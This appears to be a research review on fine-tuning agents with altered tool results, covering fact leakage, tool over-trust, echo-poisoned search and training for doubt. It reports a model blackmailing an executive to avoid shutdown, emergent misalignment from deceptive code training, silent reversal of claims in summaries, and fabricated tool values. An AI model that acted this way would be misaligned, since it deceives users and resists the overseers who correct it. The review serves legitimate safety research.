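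Extra training can damage a model even when the statements it trains on are true. Tian and Rizoiu trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on false capitals, and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by 4.39 points. A matched model trained on true capitals lost almost as much, and the 0.31-point difference was within the range of chance. For false statements about the spleen, the total loss was 8.0 points, of which only 0.2 came from the statements being false. A developer can measure the damage from altering tool results by comparing the model with one trained for equally long on the unaltered results.

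### Becoming less truthful in general

Training on bad answers to one kind of request can change a model's behaviour far outside it. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then gave harmful and deceptive answers to unrelated questions. When the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a security class, the models didn't develop this behaviour, although the code was just as insecure. The behaviour seems to have depended on whether the answers in the training data betrayed the user.

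An answer that repeats an altered tool result is closer to the security class. The user wants to know what the database contains, and the agent reports the value it finds there, 31,870. That number is wrong for the real town, but an honest assistant with the same context would give the same answer, so training on it should reinforce reading and reporting, not deception.

This argument is weaker when the model knows the true value. If a passage is altered to give Napoleon's birth year as 1820 and the target answer repeats that date without comment, training rewards the model for contradicting what it knows. The model could lower the loss either by learning to defer to its sources or by learning to assert things it has reason to think are false. Private records and invented people avoid this problem because the model has no knowledge of them to contradict.

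The available evidence doesn't show a broad loss of honesty. Context-DPO barely changed scores on TruthfulQA, and Sutradhar and Roger happened to run a harsher test, in which the model plays an office email assistant and learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The original Qwen3.6-27B blackmailed him in 121 of 240 runs. After training on false facts, followed by reinforcement learning that rewarded it for not mentioning the tag, it did so in 33 of 240. One scenario can't rule out other kinds of misbehaviour, and the false facts may have had little to do with the drop, but a general slide into dishonesty would have increased the blackmail.

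Researchers did find that the training had one side effect on what models treat as real. They asked the models whether various things were real or fictional and measured the probability of the answer "real". Some of these things were famous fictions, such as Hogwarts, and others were names invented for the test, such as the Ondari River.

| Training of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 | Invented names | Famous fictions |
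|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Documents about one false claim, no tag | 34.3% | 6.3% |
| Documents about many facts, each with its tag | 11.6% | 0.9% |

The models' confidence in real things hardly changed. Training on documents that describe nonexistent things as fact evidently makes a model more willing to accept other invented names. Having the claim in the context reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. An agent trained on many invented customers might likewise become less likely to notice that a customer doesn't exist.

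### Random values and invented names

Drawing a new value on every pass should protect best against learning a false one. Slocum and colleagues found that models' belief grew considerably stronger when they revised their documents to agree with a single story, but that more credible-looking sources made little difference. Random values remove that agreement, at least for the value itself.

Models can still learn the statement around an altered value. Tian and Rizoiu studied Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and police had charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. After training on 100 passages from the posts, models asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. The models often repeated the claim without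 the number. Misleading wording about arrests led models to make the same claim even when the training text gave the number as 24.

If a customer's balance is random but always unpaid, the model learns that the customer owes money, as with the town that always stays eligible. Some of the random balances therefore have to be zero or in credit.

If the developer invents the people and places instead, the results on Bergadena suggest that their names shouldn't resemble real ones, though random identifiers have the same drawback as anonymous placeholders. If the values are also random, the model has no stable fact to store, so natural-looking names should do less damage. Nobody seems to have tested natural-looking names with random values.

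### Examples without a tool result

Adding closed-book questions trains the model to keep its old answers. The ordinary chats in Sutradhar and Roger's mixture and KAFT's questions without passages both did this.

For private records, the model has to be trained to say that it doesn't know. Gekhman and colleagues tested "I don't know" as the training target for unknown facts. With ordinary targets, accuracy fell from 43.0% with early stopping to 38.8% after long training. With "I don't know" targets, the model was right on 61.8% of the questions it answered, and this didn't fall with longer training. But it answered only 56% to 59% of the questions, so some of the gain came from declining questions it would have got wrong.

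A developer can also restrict which weights change. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* tests this by freezing parts of the Qwen model while fine-tuning it on equal numbers of known and unknown facts. The table gives the model's accuracy on each kind.

| Weights that training could change | Unknown facts in training | Known facts in training | Known facts outside training |
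|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |

When only the attention layers were trained, the model learned how to answer the questions but almost none of the new facts. This is promising for tool use, because copying from the context relies mainly on attention. The same method also preserved facts during ordinary instruction tuning, though the responses were modestly worse. This method would be easy to add to the leakage test in the previous section, and it needs no false statements.

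### Naming the source

An agent can also attribute the value to the tool. If the database has been altered, "The database lists 31,870 residents" is still true, while "The town has 31,870 residents" is false. If the risk to general truthfulness comes from rewarding unqualified claims that contradict the model's knowledge, attribution should reduce it.

Models tend to name the prompt as the source of a false fact without being taught to. When the original Qwen3-8B followed a false fact in the tag, it almost always did so. Training on documents that stated the facts flatly weakened this habit, though the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 mostly kept it. After training on 1,000 or more facts, Qwen3.6 followed about 90% of the false facts it was given, but it did so without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time.

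Attribution probably does less to keep the value out of the weights, because the string 31,870 still follows the town's name in the target. Experiments show that a model can learn a claim even from text that explicitly labels it as false.

### Does a label contain the training?

Marking altered examples as fictional may not stop a model from believing the plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues opened every synthetic document with a warning that it was there to make language models believe something false. In another version, the warning also listed the untrue parts. Both versions reduced belief in blatantly false claims, such as a new law of gravity, but had little or no effect on belief in plausible ones. The original model could identify the documents as false when asked, but it still learned from them.

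An instruction to pretend worked much better at keeping the model from believing the false claims. The researchers trained the model on chats whose system prompt listed the claims, labeled them as false, and instructed the model to act as if they were true. After they removed the system prompt, the model no longer showed the belief. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers.

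Another possible explanation, which matters for tool results, is that the system prompt also contained the false claims, so the model could read them there and had less need to memorize them. This can't be the full explanation, because the more detailed warning also summarized the claims and didn't prevent belief. But the warning was part of a document, and if it counted toward the loss, the model was learning to produce the false claims there too. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of pretending from the effect of having a source to copy from.

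Training with a label that contains no information about the value doesn't limit the model's belief to prompts with that label. Slocum and colleagues trained all their main models on documents that began with the same short tag, which they masked from the loss. The tag made the models less likely to bring up the false claim in unrelated conversations, but they still believed it when asked about it without the tag.

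Models can learn to distrust a label, but only if the training data contains evidence that it is unreliable. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, gave famous people random aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements matching aliases to people. Each statement began with one of two meaningless tags. Statements with one tag agreed with question-and-answer pairs elsewhere in the data, while statements with the other contradicted them. When the model later trained on new statements, it learned more from those with the tag that had been reliable.

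The difference was small, and the model had learned a little even from statements that its training data contradicted. For a label such as "fictional data" to work this way, the training set would need many cases where the labelled value conflicts with a known true answer. These cases could come from closed-book questions about public facts but not from private records, because the true answers would have to appear in training.

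Even with a carefully built tag, the training weakened the models' internal reaction to false statements outside the tag, though the effect was strongest inside it. Sutradhar and Roger used a method that translates a model's internal activity into words, and counted how many of the ten strongest words at each point meant something like "false" or "wrong". For false statements in an ordinary system prompt, the count was 1.74 in the original model and 0.31 to 0.34 in the trained ones. Inside the tag, it fell from 1.46 to almost zero.

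If a label did confine the training perfectly, the model might learn to follow the tool only when it saw the label. It might then go back to memory in actual use, because the live database won't mark its replies as fictional. Sutradhar and Roger put some true facts in their tag so that the model wouldn't learn to treat tagged text as false. The equivalent for an agent is to use the same tool format for altered and unaltered results, and to vary the false values so that the model doesn't memorize them.

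## Whether models become too trusting of tools

Training on altered results rewards a model for repeating whatever the tool returns. A real tool may return a stale price, a typing error or a planted falsehood, and a model trained only to repeat will pass it on to the user. Agents already accept many wrong results without this training, which might remove what caution they have.

### How often agents accept wrong results

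Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models by intercepting tool results and changing only the part that mattered for the answer. The adoption rate in the table is the percentage of cases where the agent's final answer used the false content. The override rate is the same percentage, calculated only over items the model answers correctly without a tool.

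| Tool and change | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web search, plausible wrong answer | 68.0 | 56.4 |
| Web search, invented name or absurd number | 36.9 | 26.8 |
| Web search, answer to an unrelated question | 12.6 | 6.6 |
| Another model's summary, one claim replaced | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Code execution, number changed by up to a factor of two | 35.5 | 33.5 |

The override rate is the more worrying figure, because an agent that doesn't know an answer has little choice but to trust the tool. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several answered "Albert II" after reading altered search results. Stronger models did somewhat better. On a subset of 90 questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted about half of the plausible wrong answers and had override rates of 33% to 40%.

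An agent's reasoning often mentions a problem that its answer to the user leaves out. When two Qwen models adopted a wrong number from code execution, their reasoning mentioned a conflict 88% to 96% of the time and usually included the correct number. Across search and code execution, only 4.2% of the answers that used false content from the tools included a warning to the user.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) found that agents treated an explicit error message as a problem in 91.3% of trials and a plausible wrong value in 58.8%. The agents also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong, so they probably flagged some of the wrong values by chance. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a case in which none of eleven models questioned a spatially impossible result.

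### Does training on altered results raise the rate?

Training models to copy altered passages in a prompt makes them more trusting of those passages by design. Context-DPO made models follow many more altered passages, which counts as success on ConFiQA but would be a failure if the passage were a wrong web page. There is less evidence about tools. Yang, Song and colleagues trained models on wrong search results, but to resist them rather than repeat them. No published study appears to have trained a model only to repeat altered tool results and then measured how often it accepts wrong ones.

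Tests with passages may not predict how much models trust tools. Yang, Song and colleagues compared six models and found that agents adopted wrong code output 40.2% of the time when it came from a tool call, but 1.8% of the time when the user supplied the same output. For search results, the two rates were nearly equal.

*When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. Its prompts contain a false rule, worked examples of that rule, and then a question about the real world. One rule computes force from an object's final velocity instead of its change in velocity, which gives 24 newtons where the true answer is 8. The reported score is the number of real-world answers divided by the number of answers that match either the real world or the false rule. The memorization ratio uses the same formula, but here a high score is good.

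| Model | Before training | MetaICL | Symbol Tuning | J-ICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 27.66 | 22.89 | 26.40 | 27.43 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.51 | 24.26 | 9.77 | 33.95 |
| Qwen3-14B | 24.12 | 22.32 | 8.30 | 36.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.50 | 4.28 | 20.25 | 43.33 |

MetaICL trains a model on many tasks with worked examples in the prompt. Symbol Tuning also replaces meaningful labels with arbitrary symbols, so the model has to learn what they mean from the examples, much as it has to use the tool result when the values are random. Symbol Tuning made two of the four models far more likely to accept false information and hardly changed the other two.

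Li, Liu and colleagues propose J-ICL, a method that pairs prompts that ask the same question. In one prompt, the rule applies to the question. The other contains a different rule, but the wording shows that it is only someone's private theory or was never put into use, so the model has to give the true answer. This training improved three of the four models and also made all four better at learning from valid examples. Training a model to use its context can make it more gullible, but including examples of when not to follow the context can prevent this.

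### When a model should defer

The case for always deferring to a source is strongest when the user wants to know what it says. A doctor who asks for a summary of a patient's notes needs the symptoms the patient reported, even if they seem medically unlikely. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether models summarize faithfully, using 940 pairs of documents that differed only in whether the main claim agreed with what models believe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully summarized 99.0% of the documents that agreed, but only 66.7% of those that didn't.

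When summarizing a document, some models reversed its claim without telling the reader. On safety-related documents, Tulu-3 70B, an open model, did this 6.2% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 46.9% after DPO. A reader who sees only the summary can't detect the change, which is a serious problem if the source was right. Deferring to the source also makes sense for private records and recent events, because the model has no better information of its own.

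A model has the most reason to doubt a tool result when the user wants a true answer and doesn't care where it came from. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, argue that a model should weigh its confidence in the context against its confidence in its own knowledge. They call this situated faithfulness and measure it by averaging the model's accuracy with correct contexts and its accuracy with incorrect ones. Accuracy with incorrect contexts can't exceed the model's closed-book accuracy, because a wrong context can't help it answer a question it doesn't already know. Doubt therefore works best for stable public facts and for arithmetic, which the model can check itself.

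Giving equal weight to accuracy with correct results and accuracy with wrong results overstates the value of doubt when most of a tool's results are correct. Yang, Song and colleagues instructed agents to compare search results with their prior knowledge. This lowered adoption of wrong answers from 75.4% to 67.6%, but it also lowered accuracy with correct results from 94.2% to 90.9%. Even if every wrong answer avoided became a right one, the instruction would improve overall accuracy only if more than about 30% of search results were wrong. Instructing agents to verify conflicting results with more tool calls reduced adoption less, to 70.0%, but did not lower accuracy.

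Both sides could accept an answer that reports the tool's value and adds a separate note of doubt. Zahraei and colleagues count such an answer as faithful. The disagreement remains when an agent has to act on one value, such as a population figure it enters in a grant application. If the action is hard to undo, it makes sense for the agent to stop and ask first.

### EchoSpec

Web search adds another difficulty because many pages may repeat the same false claim. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) call paraphrased copies of a false claim echoes. For 1,114 questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, they added echoes of a false answer to a search index of 21 million passages and kept the passage with the true answer. Each search returned three passages, and agents could normally search four times.

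Eight echoes of a false answer overturned 58% to 73% of the answers that agents had previously got right. The tests covered five base models of 3 to 32 billion parameters and seven search agents trained with reinforcement learning. One of those agents, Search-R1, was four to five percentage points more likely to switch to the false answer than the model it was trained from.

The agents mostly failed because they never saw the true source. In three agents studied more closely, eight echoes overturned 25% to 34% of correct answers when the agent had found the source, and 70% to 85% when it hadn't. The echoes filled the top results, and agents stopped searching once they found a passage with an answer. Reinforcement learning with a reward for exact matches also made agents less willing to abstain. When the source had been deleted, this training reduced abstention from 47% to between 3% and 14%,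 because a wrong guess was penalized no more than declining to answer.

EchoSpec trains agents on five changes to the index, each with a known right response:

| Change to the search index | Right response |
|---|---|
| Add paraphrases of the true source | Original answer |
| Add echoes of the true answer | Original answer |
| Add echoes of a false answer | Original answer |
| Rewrite the true source to give a false answer | False answer |
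| Delete the true source | Abstain |

The true and false echoes differ only in the answer, so an agent can't tell them apart by style. The rewritten source is a counterfactual result like those in earlier sections. The agent therefore learns to accept a false value from the main source but to reject it when it appears only in unsupported claims.

Before reinforcement learning, the agent trains on 3,582 examples of successful searches. A 32-billion-parameter model produces these with the help of a hint that names the articles to find, but the agent sees the examples without the hint. Untrained agents rarely search past the echoes, so without this step, reinforcement learning would have little good behaviour to reward.

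In the second stage, the agent earns 1 point for answering correctly after finding the source, or for abstaining when the source is gone. A correct answer without finding the source earns 0.25, abstaining on an answerable question earns 0, and any other response loses 0.1. If an agent has found the source and has probability p of being right, answering earns p − 0.1(1 − p) on average, which is better than abstaining if p is above 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. If it hasn't found the source on an answerable question, the threshold rises to 0.1/0.35, or about 29%. A bonus for finding relevant articles doesn't affect these thresholds, because the agent receives it whether or not it answers.

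GRPO normally divides rewards by their spread within each group of responses. If a group contains only abstentions and wrong answers, this cancels the size of the penalty, so a penalty of 0.1 has the same effect as a penalty of 10. With this division, agents abstained on 61% to 79% of answerable questions within 50 training steps. Yang, Zeng and Li removed the division.

The table compares models before training, after reinforcement learning with the exact-match reward, and after EchoSpec. All figures are percentages.

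| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B, before | Exact match | EchoSpec | Llama-3.1-8B, before | Exact match | EchoSpec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers overturned by one echo | 41.9 | 35.2 | 14.3 | 37.3 | 33.8 | 11.1 |
| Correct answers overturned by eight echoes | 58.8 | 67.7 | 28.9 | 70.0 | 66.7 | 30.6 |
| Source found despite eight echoes | 7.1 | 15.9 | 25.8 | 10.8 | 17.6 | 26.5 |
| Accuracy with eight echoes | 5.5 | 8.1 | 16.7 | 3.8 | 9.8 | 17.2 |
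| Abstained when the source was deleted | 49.2 | 1.4 | 37.6 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 52.5 |

EchoSpec roughly halved the damage from eight echoes and worked about as well with two search engines not used in training. But accuracy was still only about 17%, and the method had several drawbacks. The Qwen agent abstained on 27.8% of questions even when the source was available, only about ten percentage points less than when the source was gone. On seven standard benchmarks, it answered 34.9% of questions correctly, compared with 38.4% for Search-R1, although it was right more often when it did answer (47.1% against 38.4%).

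It was also less resistant to echoes written by a model other than the one that had supplied its training echoes. Eight echoes from the other model overturned 38.8% of its correct answers, compared with 19.0% for eight from the model used in training.

The drawback most relevant to altered tool results appeared when the source had been rewritten. The Qwen EchoSpec agent gave the new answer 13.5% and 16.9% of the time on the two test sets. That was up from 7.9% and 10.2% before training but below the best released agent's 20.1% and 23.1%, partly because the EchoSpec agent sometimes abstained when a passage contradicted its memory. Training a model to doubt its tools can therefore undo some of the copying that altered results are meant to teach.

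### What a same-type swap leaves out

Suppose a model remembers that a town has 48,213 residents, and a tool returns 31,870. The table gives three ways this could happen.

| Why the tool returns 31,870 | Right answer |
|---|---|
| The developer swapped the value for training | 31,870 |
| A new census found that the town had shrunk | 31,870 |
| A clerk entered another town's figure | 31,870, with a warning |

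The model's input is the same in all three cases, so the model cannot give the warning only when it is needed. The swap also trains it never to give the warning. If the model warns with probability q, the plain answer has probability at most 1 − q, so the loss on each swapped example is at least −ln(1 − q), which is lowest when q is zero. A different-type swap has the same problem if its target repeats the absurd value without a warning.

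Models seem to find it hard to catch a false answer in an otherwise true passage. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) made false passages by replacing only the answer in true ones. Given these passages, six open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters switched to the false answer on 75.4% of the questions they had answered correctly without a passage.

### Examples that teach doubt

A training example that teaches doubt needs a clue in the context that the tool result may be wrong. The developer could set the town's population to 31,870 but give a county total of 117,387. If the other two towns have 39,402 and 32,885 residents, the total implies a population of 45,100. The target answer would report both population figures and explain that the town's eligibility for the grant depends on which is right. In a paired example, the county total would be 104,157, which is consistent with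 31,870, and the target would give the answer without a caveat. None of the altered numbers is true, so these examples can train the model to doubt tool results without leading it to memorize the real population.

Training a model to correct the tool from memory is riskier because the target contains a true value that appears nowhere in the context, and such targets are the most likely to cause leakage. Such training may be acceptable for public facts. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) reports a 22.89% improvement over earlier methods on false contexts and no loss on accurate ones. For private records, the model should instead be trained to flag the problem or abstain.

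The irrelevant results used in training should include near misses, such as California's minimum wage for 2016 when the user asked about 2015. KAFT's irrelevant contexts and DisentQA's unanswerable examples teach a model to ignore passages that don't answer the question, but a search may return passages that almost do. In the MisleadQA tests, true passages about the wrong year, place or entity changed 29.3% of correct answers. Models recognized only 62.4% of these passages as not applying to the question, and even when they did, they chose the wrong answer 20.3% of the time. Training examples therefore have to teach models to answer correctly as well as to judge relevance.

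Training examples with contradictory sources should vary whether the correct or the false passage comes first. Models chose the false answer 3.9% of the time when the correct passage came first and 38.1% of the time when the false one did. The model should also learn to check a result against a different source. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) found that a second attempt helped agents when a tool gave one wrong result, but they still adopted wrong answers when the tool repeated its error.

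The developer can use negative populations, future dates or totals smaller than their parts as implausible values. Agents already catch some implausible values. They adopted 14.7% of incorrect code results when the sign was wrong, compared with 56.3% when the sign was right. The data also needs surprising but correct values, or the model may learn to reject anything unusual.

Training on examples of good behaviour doesn't always help. Yang, Song and colleagues fine-tuned three models on successful trajectories, including some that resisted wrong search results, and two of the models then adopted wrong results more often. For GPT-OSS-20B, the rate of adopting wrong results rose from 68.8% to 78.6%, and accuracy with correct results fell from 94.5% to 85.6%. DPO helped all three models, but by at most 4.7 points. EchoSpec may have worked better because it taught agents to find the true source.

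A fixed format can make it easier for the model to report doubt. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi and Kenzhebayev (2026) gave agents unusable tool results, and the agents invented a value or a false excuse in 14.10% of responses. Requiring the agents to state, before answering, whether retrieval had succeeded reduced this to 0.87%. When a result is readable but suspicious, a training target could use a similar line, followed by the tool's value and the reason for doubt.

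Zhang and colleagues found that adding answerable questions to the training data made models answer more often without evidence, while adding unanswerable ones made them decline questions they could have answered. A developer should therefore measure both errors on a separate set of tool results that contains wrong values about as often as the real tool is likely to return them.
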